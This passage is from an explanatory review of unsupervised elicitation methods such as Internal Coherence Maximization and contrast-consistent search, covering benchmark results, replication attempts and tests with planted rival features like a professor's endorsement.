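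This shows that larger groups of self-labelled items can help, but it does not distinguish between the two accounts. The datasets had no deliberately planted rival rule, and a familiar category such as sentiment may well be the rule the model applies most confidently. In that case both accounts predict a rise. The entropy term and the balanced demonstrations also ruled out the constant labelling, the most obvious confident rival. The main fine-tuning runs used N = 16, below the crossover in the example. A sharper test would include the professor's answers, increase N past the predicted crossover, and record which rule the labels followed.

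On film reviews, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 68.6% without demonstrations, 61.0% with correct ones and 54.3% with self-labelled ones. This fits the earlier expectation that joint inference helps only where correct demonstrations help.

Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, tested much longer prompts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini labelled new items using 16 correct examples, and the most confident tenth of these labels became demonstrations. On some tasks, the best results came with 1,000 or more self-labelled demonstrations. Without the confidence filter, the method did worse than the 16 correct examples alone in 20 of 32 settings.

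The crossover argument predicts that more self-chosen labels can do harm when the model chooses them to fit one another. The gains do not count against this prediction, because in this method the model labelled each item separately, using the same correct examples, so one doubtful label could not influence the next. Gu and colleagues also report each task's result at its best number of demonstrations, which makes the gains from long prompts look more dependable than they would be for someone who had to choose the number in advance.

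When they fed new labels back into the prompt, they capped the number of demonstrations to keep long prompts from hurting performance. They found that at least half of the new items should be chosen for variety. Choosing only items similar to those already labelled made the demonstrations too uniform and the predictions biased.

When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM, their results followed the pattern we would expect from the crossover argument. They ran the published code on the chatbot comparisons, and label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On a task of guessing which blog post a man had written, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings matched the originals, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

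A more confident rule may have taken over, but nobody identified one. Poor use of longer prompts or an early run of mistakes could produce the same curve. Without gold labels, nobody could have known when to stop.

The clearest contrast between correct and self-chosen labels comes from fine-tuning, which context length doesn't limit. Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged two training sets more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on gold labels gained about 10 percentage points. Their simple self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra items still didn't help. This agrees with the prediction that self-chosen labels don't supply new evidence, though Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets.

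### Replacing the prompt with fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues avoid the window with a scalable variant of ICM. It stores the labels' influence in the model's weights, so the prompt needs to contain only the item to be labelled:

1. The base model labels every item without demonstrations. Within each group of items linked by a consistency rule, the most confident label stays and the others change to agree with it.
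2. The procedure divides the items at random into several parts, called folds, and keeps linked items in the same fold. Otherwise a swapped copy in the training data could give away an item's label.
3. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all the other folds. That copy then relabels the fold it has not trained on.
4. It repairs contradictions in the new labels in the same way as in step 1.
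5. It merges the folds, trains the model on the combined labels and returns to step 2 for another round.

With 5,000 items in ten folds, each copy trains on 4,500 labels and predicts the other 500. Exact mutual predictability would require 5,000 copies, each trained on all but one of the labels. The copies can also train in parallel, whereas the original search adds labels one by one.

Fine-tuning on the labels instead of putting them in the prompt removes the cap on their number and the quadratic growth in model runs. It also avoids the problems of long prompts, although it can be sensitive to the order of its data. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, fine-tuning kept improving with more data while in-context accuracy declined, which supports fine-tuning when data is plentiful.

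The variant still lacks outside evidence, and it drops two features of the original search. It never computes the full score, so it cannot reject changes that lower that score. It also starts by labelling everything without demonstrations, which often left the original search stuck with poor labels. After the first round, the published procedure starts each round with a model that has already trained on every label, including those in the fold it will relabel next. Old labels can therefore influence their replacements, which could help a mistaken rule persist.

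Wen and colleagues used the variant to train reward models on 512 or 5,000 unlabelled pairs. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better answer, the larger set raised average accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Claude 4 Sonnet. More self-labelled data can thus help in practice, but the gain does not show that the labels became more accurate, since a larger training set can also teach a model to apply the same rule more reliably.

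### How many unlabelled items to use

The conjecture by Qiu and colleagues that pretraining can take the place of gold labels also covers the right number of unlabelled items. Too few would do little to discourage overfitting, while too many could overwhelm what the model learned from correct examples in pretraining. At the right number, maximising coherence alone should give nearly the same result as fitting the correct examples with a penalty for complexity. Their formula implies:

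```
number of unlabelled items ∝ a² / (b × e²)
```

Here a is the average number of bits needed to encode the label of an earlier example, b is the same average for the correct labels of the new items, and e is the error rate on the earlier examples. Halving e, with the rest unchanged, would quadruple the recommended number. Qiu and colleagues also expect the number to grow with the amount of pretraining data that resembles the task.

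This is unproved, and the argument for it assumes that total training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that averages over items stabilise as the set grows. The paper gives the exact estimate cautiously and suggests searching for the best number instead. But judging the results of that search requires some correct labels, which pure self-labelling doesn't have.

They think the best number is probably much larger than current in-context methods use, so they recommend methods based on training. The crossover argument can support using small sets instead. Both can be right for different tasks, because a large set is safe only if the correct labelling is also the one the model finds most coherent.

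## How well do self-assigned labels match the truth on ordinary benchmarks?

On standard datasets, models that learn from self-assigned labels usually score within a few points of those that learn from gold labels, and sometimes beat those that learn from ordinary human labels. These datasets involve concepts such as correctness, sentiment and helpfulness, which appear often in a base model's training text. Prompts with random labels produce much of the same gain, so the scores alone don't show how much the search for coherent labels contributes.

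### ICM on four classification tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and comparisons of chatbot responses (Alpaca). In a fourth task, the model judged which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM labelled 2,560 training items each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA and 2,048 for Alpaca. The test sets for these three contained 2,971, 1,000 and 933 items respectively.

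The GSM8K experiment used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, and the TruthfulQA and Alpaca experiments used the 70-billion-parameter version. For these three tasks, the model was fine-tuned on the labels before the test. For author gender, the labels served as demonstrations in a prompt. The figures come from the January 2026 revision of the paper, except the 65% for author gender, which Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues attribute to the paper.

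| Task | No demonstrations or training | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator per item) |
| Author gender | 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% (gold) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM closed about 96% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained on gold labels. The remaining 1.1-point gaps are about as large as chance would produce with test sets of this size.

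The Alpaca result is less secure. With 933 test items, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a 2.5-point lead is suggestive at best. The human training labels also came from one person per item, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. ICM therefore beat single-annotator labels, which is a weaker result than beating more careful human labels.

The author-gender task was meant to show that ICM can draw out abilities that people lack. Five annotators were only 60% accurate on a sample of 100 test items and 53.8% accurate on 48 training items. But the base model already did better than the annotators without any demonstrations, scoring about 75% when Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the baseline. With gold demonstrations it scored 78%, so on their figures any labelling method could add at most a few points.

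Model size matters, as the crossover argument would suggest. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and matched them with the larger one, which presumably applies the concept of truth more confidently. Labels from GPT-4o, chosen by majority vote over ten samples, gave lower accuracy than ICM on all four tasks. Contrast-consistent search also did worse than ICM on the three tasks where Wen and colleagues compared them, scoring 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca.

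Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran it on a copy of the data without labels. One co-author reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Two tests of what the labels contain

Wen and colleagues tested whether high accuracy could mean only that the model tolerates mistakes in its training labels. They randomly flipped some gold labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as demonstrations for Llama models. The ICM labels always gave substantially better results, so the kind of mistake matters as well as the number.

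Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. When ICM mislabels an example, that understanding probably leads to the same wrong label, so the mistake still counts as evidence for it. Suppose that ICM's labels and a set of randomly corrupted labels are both 80% accurate, and that the model gives the labels it favours a probability of 0.9. Each ICM label could then provide up to 2.20 nats of evidence against the reversed rule, while labels in the corrupted set would provide an average of 1.32 each.

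The difference would hardly affect an ideal learner. Even at 1.32 nats per label, 160 demonstrations provide more than 200 nats, which is ample to identify the task. The large gap in accuracy fits better with the lookup mechanism that Gao and Gao found, in which the network copies labels from similar examples and would therefore copy random mistakes too. The test shows that ICM's labels follow a pattern that the model can use easily. It can't show whether that pattern is correctness or a close substitute, such as how careful a solution looks, because either would be easier to follow than correct labels with random errors mixed in.

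*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found something similar when it used ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer opinion surveys. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the labels were 75% accurate for Brazil and 83.5% for Britain. On one of the two survey datasets, prompts with 20 or 30 ICM labels still gave better predictions than prompts with the same number of gold labels. The paper suggests that consistent labels may help a model learn more than accurate ones when there are few examples.

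In the other test, Wen and colleagues varied the labels ICM starts with, which are normally random. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, they tried starting labels that were correct, random or all wrong. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately.

Wen and colleagues attribute the limited damage to the search's ability to revise early mistakes. But the search can correct a wrong label only if the model still favours the right one with the wrong ones in its context. Under the earlier assumptions, eight reversed labels would supply 17.6 nats of evidence for the reversed rule, and an ideal learner with only a moderate prior for the usual rule would label everything backwards. The limited damage therefore suggests that the model has a strong prior for the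 ordinary meaning of "True" and "False".

TruthfulQA may also make a reversal less likely. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the wrong answers to a question often contradict one another, so a model will assign a low probability to all of them being true. Labels might reverse more easily on a dataset without this feature. The published test covers only one dataset and one small model.

### A Claude assistant trained without human preference labels

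Wen and colleagues used the scalable variant of ICM, which stores labels in the weights, for a more realistic task. They had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label whether one response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other in each of 5,000 pairs. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels of the kind used for commercial products.

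On RewardBench, whether self-assigned labels did better than human labels depended on the strength of the model and the number of human labels. Reward models trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat those trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When both kinds of reward model were trained on 5,000 pairs, self-labelling was slightly better for Haiku, but human labels were better on average for Sonnet.

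The human labels made the most difference on two hard parts of the test, difficult chat comparisons and mathematics. Most of the reward models scored close to chance there, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. One would expect this if self-labelling mainly draws out judgements a model can already make, while good outside labels can also teach it new ones.

Wen and colleagues then used each Sonnet reward model to train an assistant on 250,000 attempts at mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants' responses about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, while the other did better on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were especially good on those subjects.

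Training with the self-labelled reward model was also faster, by a factor of 2.5 on chat. These results are the best evidence that self-labelling can work at commercial scale, but the final scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with that model's standards.

Wen and colleagues make a more modest claim in the revision than in the first version. In June 2025, they reported that a reward model and an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku had both beaten their human-supervised counterparts. In the revision, with the stronger Sonnet model, ICM matched human supervision for the assistant and fell behind it for the reward model.

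### Joint inference on 13 language tasks

Gadetsky and colleagues tested their two methods on 13 language tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. Each task had 2,000 items for self-labelling and 1,000 for testing, except for one smaller dataset. Average accuracy rose from 60.1% without demonstrations to 79.3% with repeated relabelling and 83.1% with unsupervised fine-tuning. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the average to 57.0%.

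The table shows the averages, one typical success and the tasks with notable gaps. All figures are percentages.

| Task | No demonstrations | Self-labelled demonstrations | Correct demonstrations | Fine-tuning without gold labels | Fine-tuning on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 77.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| Subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 42.9 | 74.2 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
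| Six types of question (TREC) | 42.7 | 59.0 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 93.7 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 55.5 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 78.2 | 89.5 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 34.3 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 72.0 | 84.7 |
| Choosing the next event (HellaSwag) | 46.0 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 87.1 |
| Average of all 13 | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 90.1 |

Comparing self-labelled with correct demonstrations is the best way to tell whether the model found the right task, because the two prompts differ only in their labels. Gadetsky and colleagues count the two as tied on 10 of the 13 tasks, and the exceptions are SUBJ, TREC and QNLI.

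Comparing self-labelling with fine-tuning on gold labels is different from comparing it with correct demonstrations, as the HellaSwag results show. Correct demonstrations barely beat self-labelled ones, so the model seems to have understood the task either way. Gold fine-tuning scored 28 points higher than correct demonstrations, presumably because it made the model better at the task.

The TREC result looks more like a failure to find the task. The six categories are conventions that the dataset's creators chose, and a model has no obvious way to work out where they drew the boundaries. Self-labelling scored 13 points below correct demonstrations and, with fine-tuning, 32 points below gold labels. This fits the prediction that self-labelling does worst where the intended rule has a low prior.

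The most impressive improvement is on SUBJ, where the base model began below the 50% expected from guessing and fine-tuning without gold labels brought it to 95.4%. Considering the items together evidently led the model to apply a distinction it could already make. Relabelling reached only 74.2% on the same task, so the choice of search method can matter as much as the objective.

Gadetsky and colleagues also found that a small model can learn a task well when a larger model computes the joint score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 57.4% when it scored its own labels, and to 74.4% when a 70-billion-parameter model did the scoring. With gold labels, it reached 75.5%.

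Their largest gain was in solving GSM8K problems rather than judging proposed solutions. Relabelling raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model from 52.2% to 91.4%, slightly above the 89.9% it reached with correct demonstrations. Wen and colleagues warn that Qwen models have seen so much benchmark material in training that even random rewards can raise their scores. The Llama result is probably a better guide. The same method raised its score from 42.5% to 52.8%, compared with 55.7% with correct demonstrations.

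### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues used the same datasets to test which parts of ICM matter. In their simplest baseline, the prompt contained items with random labels, half "True" and half "False". Across the datasets, this closed 53–93% of the gap between using no demonstrations and using many gold-labelled ones. Fine-tuning on labels produced with such prompts closed 62–96% of the corresponding gap.

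On Alpaca, a single demonstration with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of prompts with gold labels. On GSM8K, four random demonstrations raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, while gold demonstrations reached 68%. Correct labels therefore added about seven points on GSM8K and at most one point on Alpaca. The rest of the improvement came from showing the model what kind of text it was continuing, as in the earlier experiments by Min and colleagues.

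The Alpaca result is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' finding that random labelling mistakes do substantial harm. Their prompts were much longer, so the mistakes may have had more effect.

A trailing space in the original prompts may also have affected the results. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a prompt that ends with a space looks as if a number should follow, and the model's top predictions were mostly numbers. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without demonstrations and more with random demonstrations. The space therefore somewhat lowered the published baselines, and possibly ICM's own results.

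Bootstrapping closed most of the performance gap between random and gold labels, though on GSM8K it took at least two rounds to make much difference. Combined with consistency rules, it closed 83–100% of the gap when the labels were used in prompts and 91–99% when they were used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the model's unaided predictions, after making them consistent, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. Choosing only confident predictions as demonstrations helped little after several rounds of bootstrapping.

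Random labels generally worked, but on author gender they made the model significantly worse than no demonstrations. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match gold demonstrations on this task, which suggests that the model could already do it and that the random labels interfered.

The TruthfulQA result needs separate caution because ICM used the gold labels to group answers for its consistency check. Removing the label column would not remove this information if the groups were kept. ICM's largest lead over GPT-4o's labels, nine points, was on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o labelled the answers without these groups. The leak is unlikely to explain the whole result, since making the model's unaided predictions consistent in the same way was not enough to match fine-tuning on gold labels there.

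The near tie with gold labels also depends on small training sets. Gold labels did better once the sets were more than ten times larger. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that larger gold sets teach the model something new rather than only bringing out what it already knows.

### Attempts to reproduce ICM

The reruns by Shrivastava and colleagues described earlier are a more direct challenge, because the accuracy of Alpaca labels fell from about 75% to 46%. On author gender, accuracy peaked at 65%, which was no better than the untrained model in the original paper.

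The settings matched the originals, so they don't explain the collapse. The revised ICM paper still calls mutual predictability the most important part of the method, but the mentor of the follow-up project wrote under the 2025 post by Wen and colleagues of being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Fabien Roger is an author of both the revision and the follow-up. In other forum comments, Wen argues that unsupervised elicitation could work on tasks beyond human ability, but that doesn't address why the reruns failed.

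A commenter on the 2025 post who was replicating the work also found that consistency and words such as "truthfulness" in the prompt mattered more. In another informal replication, *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, mychiffonn left out the repair of contradictions and got 56–60% on 100 TruthfulQA items in four runs. Those runs used different models and a tiny sample, so they are weak evidence about the full method.

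### Moral judgements

Another group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset, Norm Bank, contains crowdsourced judgements of everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 items, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, including the smaller Llama model, whose accuracy was close to chance before ICM.

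Another test used ETHICS, a benchmark divided by type of moral reasoning, with about 1,000 items for each type. ICM again did best on familiar judgements, here the commonsense cases, where it raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% and a Mistral model's from 67% to 96%. It did worst on utilitarian comparisons, which involve judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, and raised the same models only from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60%.

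Fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched or slightly exceeded fine-tuning on human labels on most tasks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Alizadeh and colleagues describe their human-label baseline as starting from chat models, while the self-labelled version started from base models.

The gold labels here are also judgements by groups of people, and those for ETHICS came from annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. A model would score very well if it labelled each act as most such people would. These datasets therefore cannot separate moral judgement from knowledge of popular opinion, and popular opinion is one of the rival rules that self-labelling is supposed to avoid.

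A third test measured social bias using 8,094 statements, each saying that people of a particular identity have, or should have, a particular human right. Base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. Every statement affirms a right, so a degenerate labelling that marked everything "True" would have no failures. ICM's objective favours this kind of labelling unless a consistency rule prevents it, so the improvement is weak evidence of better moral reasoning.

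### Do these benchmarks test task identification?

Self-assigned labels mostly don't match the truth on ordinary benchmarks. A good test of whether self-labelling can identify a task needs a large difference in score between correct and uninformative labels. On Alpaca, that difference was less than one point when the labels were used in prompts, so almost any balanced labelling would have looked successful. The difference is larger on GSM8K, but still smaller than the gap between the untrained model's score and the score with gold labels suggests.

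A model can also score poorly without demonstrations on a task it is able to do. Wen and colleagues cite their Llama models' near-chance scores as a sign that the models had not memorised the benchmarks. But a few examples with random labels raised accuracy by 10 points or more, so an unfamiliar prompt can hide ability, and it could hide memorised answers just as easily.

The choice of datasets also helps self-assigned labels match the truth. Canavan and colleagues note that standard benchmarks usually have balanced labels, questions with definite answers and no feature that the model finds more readily than truth. Quite different methods can succeed under these conditions. On several standard datasets for finding truth in a model's activations, a method modelled on mutual predictability did about as well as contrast-consistent search, and both often came close to training with gold labels.

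These results are good evidence for the more limited claim that a base model has often already learned a task and needs little help to apply it. Qiu and colleagues describe self-labelling as semi-supervised once pretraining counts as part of the process, which fits these results because human text has already supplied the concepts and the usual meanings of the label words. The SUBJ result shows that considering items together can then bring out a distinction the model was not using. ICM did no better than guessing where neither the text nor the wording favoured the intended rule, as with a private preference for poems about the sun.

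Before running any search, a developer can check how informative a benchmark is by comparing the accuracy from randomly labelled demonstrations with the accuracy from gold-labelled ones. If the two are similar, a high score for self-assigned labels is weak evidence that the method found the right task. If gold labels help a great deal, the benchmark is a worthwhile test of self-assigned labels, provided the gold labels teach a rule that a prompt can convey.

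## What happens when another feature is more salient than the intended one?

On most of the benchmarks described so far, the intended rule had no prominent rival. When researchers add a rival that the model finds more easily, most methods for eliciting a model's knowledge become less accurate, and some follow the rival instead. Farquhar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 as an objection to contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that looks for truth in a model's internal activations.

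### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when it writes something false. CCS therefore ignores the model's answers and uses its activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing text:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers it "Yes" and one that answers it "No".
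2. Record the model's activations for each statement.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the word "Yes" or "No".
4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability that the statement is true. Choose the probe's weights to minimise the loss below, averaged over all the questions.

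```
loss for one question = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²  +  [min(p₊, p₋)]²
                          consistency          confidence
```

Here p₊ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" statement and p₋ its probability for the "No" statement. The consistency term is zero when the two add up to 1. Giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the confidence term pushes one of the two towards zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

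CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted to contain equal numbers of each label, and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one to mislead the models, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They argued that CCS works because few features other than truth would satisfy its consistency requirement.

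### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the requirement perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. The property could be whether a professor endorsed the answer, or the result of a coin flip. Now take a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" statement and 1 − h for the "No" statement:

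```
consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0
confidence  = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0        because h is either 0 or 1
```

The loss is zero, its lowest possible value, and the probe's answers follow h exactly. A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. It uses a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Replacing p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ on any set of questions flips the answers to those questions but leaves this loss unchanged. Any probe can therefore be turned into one with the same loss and completely different answers.

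These theorems show only that such probes exist. A real probe can use only features that the activations contain in a suitable form, and which feature it finds depends on the model, the prompt and the fitting procedure. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three models with 11 to 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, each prompt about a film review ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With the largest model, Chinchilla, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

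The experiment with Alice's opinions used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review, and asked "What do you think?" The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result with a model trained to follow instructions.

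Another experiment used an opinion that the prompt only implied. In the prompt, a character named Alice classified texts by topic and answered correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla repeated her wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. Two simpler methods, which split the activations along their main direction of variation (PCA) or into two clusters (k-means), stayed accurate.

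The results with Alice's stated opinions have other possible explanations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt. The prompt also described everyone as copying Alice, so the model had good reason to expect her answer. The experiment therefore shows that the loss cannot distinguish truth from a character's opinion, but it doesn't show that the model confused them.

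Consistency may contribute little to CCS's success. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA made similar predictions, even though PCA ignores consistency. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that one of CCS's two loss terms is necessary for a different reason than its original motivation, and argues for defining consistency in relative terms. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the statements, but the next most salient one need not be knowledge.

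### Does mutual predictability answer the objection?

Wen and colleagues accept that many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency, but reply that ICM addresses this by adding mutual predictability. This answers part of the objection. Labels chosen by coin flips satisfy the CCS loss as well as true labels do, but they cannot be predicted from one another. With the confidences assumed earlier, the mutual predictability of 100 labels is about −69 if they follow no rule and −10.5 if they follow correctness. Mutual predictability therefore excludes nearly all the arbitrary labellings that the theorem allows.

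But labels that follow the professor's endorsement score −3.0, because the model can apply that rule more confidently. "Banana" and "Shed" could also score well, because a model could easily learn from demonstrations which word goes with which label. The task's wording may discourage such an odd rule, but it discourages following an expert much less.

Farquhar and colleagues base their conjecture about future methods on the idea that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more consistency requirements may not exclude them. They doubt Burns's more optimistic suggestion that only a few features may resemble truth, which would let people list them and identify the model's knowledge.

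The theory by Qiu and colleagues supports a more favourable view of the same situation, because its guarantees are strongest when the model's prior is close to the process that generates the correct answers. Tests in which a professor endorses a randomly chosen answer violate this condition by design, so they may be harsher than normal use. But the condition is also violated without anyone planning it when a misconception is widespread or when experts on a subject are often wrong.

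Wen and colleagues found ICM more accurate than CCS, but their datasets had no planted rival feature, so the comparison doesn't test their reply. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, a probe based on mutual predictability performed about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods look for a direction in the activations that separates the items into two groups with a wide gap between them, and that neither objective depends on what the groups mean.

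### A preference the model couldn't guess

Wen and colleagues designed one task in the ICM paper to be impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The gold label was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but they asked the model only which poem was better. ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than random guessing.

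This agrees with prediction 1, that self-labelling should fail on a concept the model wouldn't apply unprompted. We would expect 50% accuracy whether the labels followed poetic quality, some other rule unrelated to the sun, or no rule at all.

The scoring formula suggests that the search, not the objective, caused the failure. The sun rule gives every pair a definite label, and checking for a word is easy, so a model that had learned the rule from a few demonstrations could probably apply it with high confidence. Since mutual predictability nearly removes the penalty for a low prior, the sun labelling may have scored at least as well as a labelling based on quality. But ICM's search adds whichever label the model assigns the highest probability, so it had little chance of reaching a rule with a low prior.

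### Adding rival features to maths problems

Canavan and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of salient rival features. They compared prompting methods, including bootstrapping, with several kinds of probe, including CCS and PCA. They did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. They chose bootstrapping partly because it had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

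Their main test, the source of the running example, used maths problems from GSM8K. In each experiment, they added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution for each problem. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

| Added feature | Change to the problem | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A line reports that a professor gave the same answer as one solution | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
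| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

If the labels had followed the professor completely, accuracy would have fallen to 50%. All three rules are equally consistent, and each would flip its label if someone swapped the two solutions, so consistency cannot explain why endorsement did the most harm.

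Canavan and colleagues suggest that endorsement is the most salient feature and tense the least. This fits prediction 3, that a rival feature should win when the model can predict its labels more confidently. But they infer this ranking from the size of the drops, so the experiment can't show that salience caused them. Endorsement may also have a higher prior, because it is naturally connected to the phrase "more correct" and tense isn't. Testing the theory properly would require measuring how confidently the model applies each rule before measuring the drop each feature causes.

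A better grasp of arithmetic should reduce the damage, so school maths would be a poor test of salience in the strongest current models. A good test would need problems near the limit of their ability, which are also the problems for which developers would most want to use self-labelling.

### Political stance and toxic comments

Two other tests used naturally occurring features. One used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated to the first, for political stance. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method produced labels that agreed better with political stance than with factual correctness, as intended. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

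One of the failed methods was a probe trained on correct labels for simple number comparisons, so correct labels on an easy task didn't prevent failure on a harder one. The LIAR result fits prediction 3, although political stance is also much easier to judge than truth. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the claims are true, and would then have low confidence in the intended rule.

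The other test used Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping's labels matched sexual explicitness better.

This exception matters for ICM because bootstrapping is the tested method most similar to it. Bootstrapping uses the model's answers to the question, while a probe such as CCS finds whatever separates the activations. The wording of a prompt may therefore steer bootstrapping more effectively. But the wording wasn't enough on LIAR, so the exception is only a modest reason to expect ICM to find the intended feature when another is more salient.

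Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles of probes and mixtures of unsupervised and supervised training, which helped on some datasets but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, but this did not appreciably improve results on the problems that included a professor's endorsement.

### Unbalanced training sets

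Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of labels in the training set. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

We should expect CCS and PCA to fail when every claim in the training set is false. A prompt is then right exactly when it ends by calling the claim false, so subtracting the group averages should remove information about both the last word and the truth of the statement. The same argument applies when every claim is true.

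On GSM8K, the probes did significantly worse when every training solution was correct, as expected. But when every solution was incorrect, they performed about as well as with balanced data, or better. Neither the argument about averages nor the theory of in-context learning predicts this. One possible explanation is that wrong solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are, while correct solutions look more alike. That variation would leave some information about correctness after the subtraction. The explanation would need a separate test.

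The methods did much worse on a more realistic task. Each item was a sequence of ten computer commands, which was either safe or ended by downloading and running malware. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons instead of these commands. That probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

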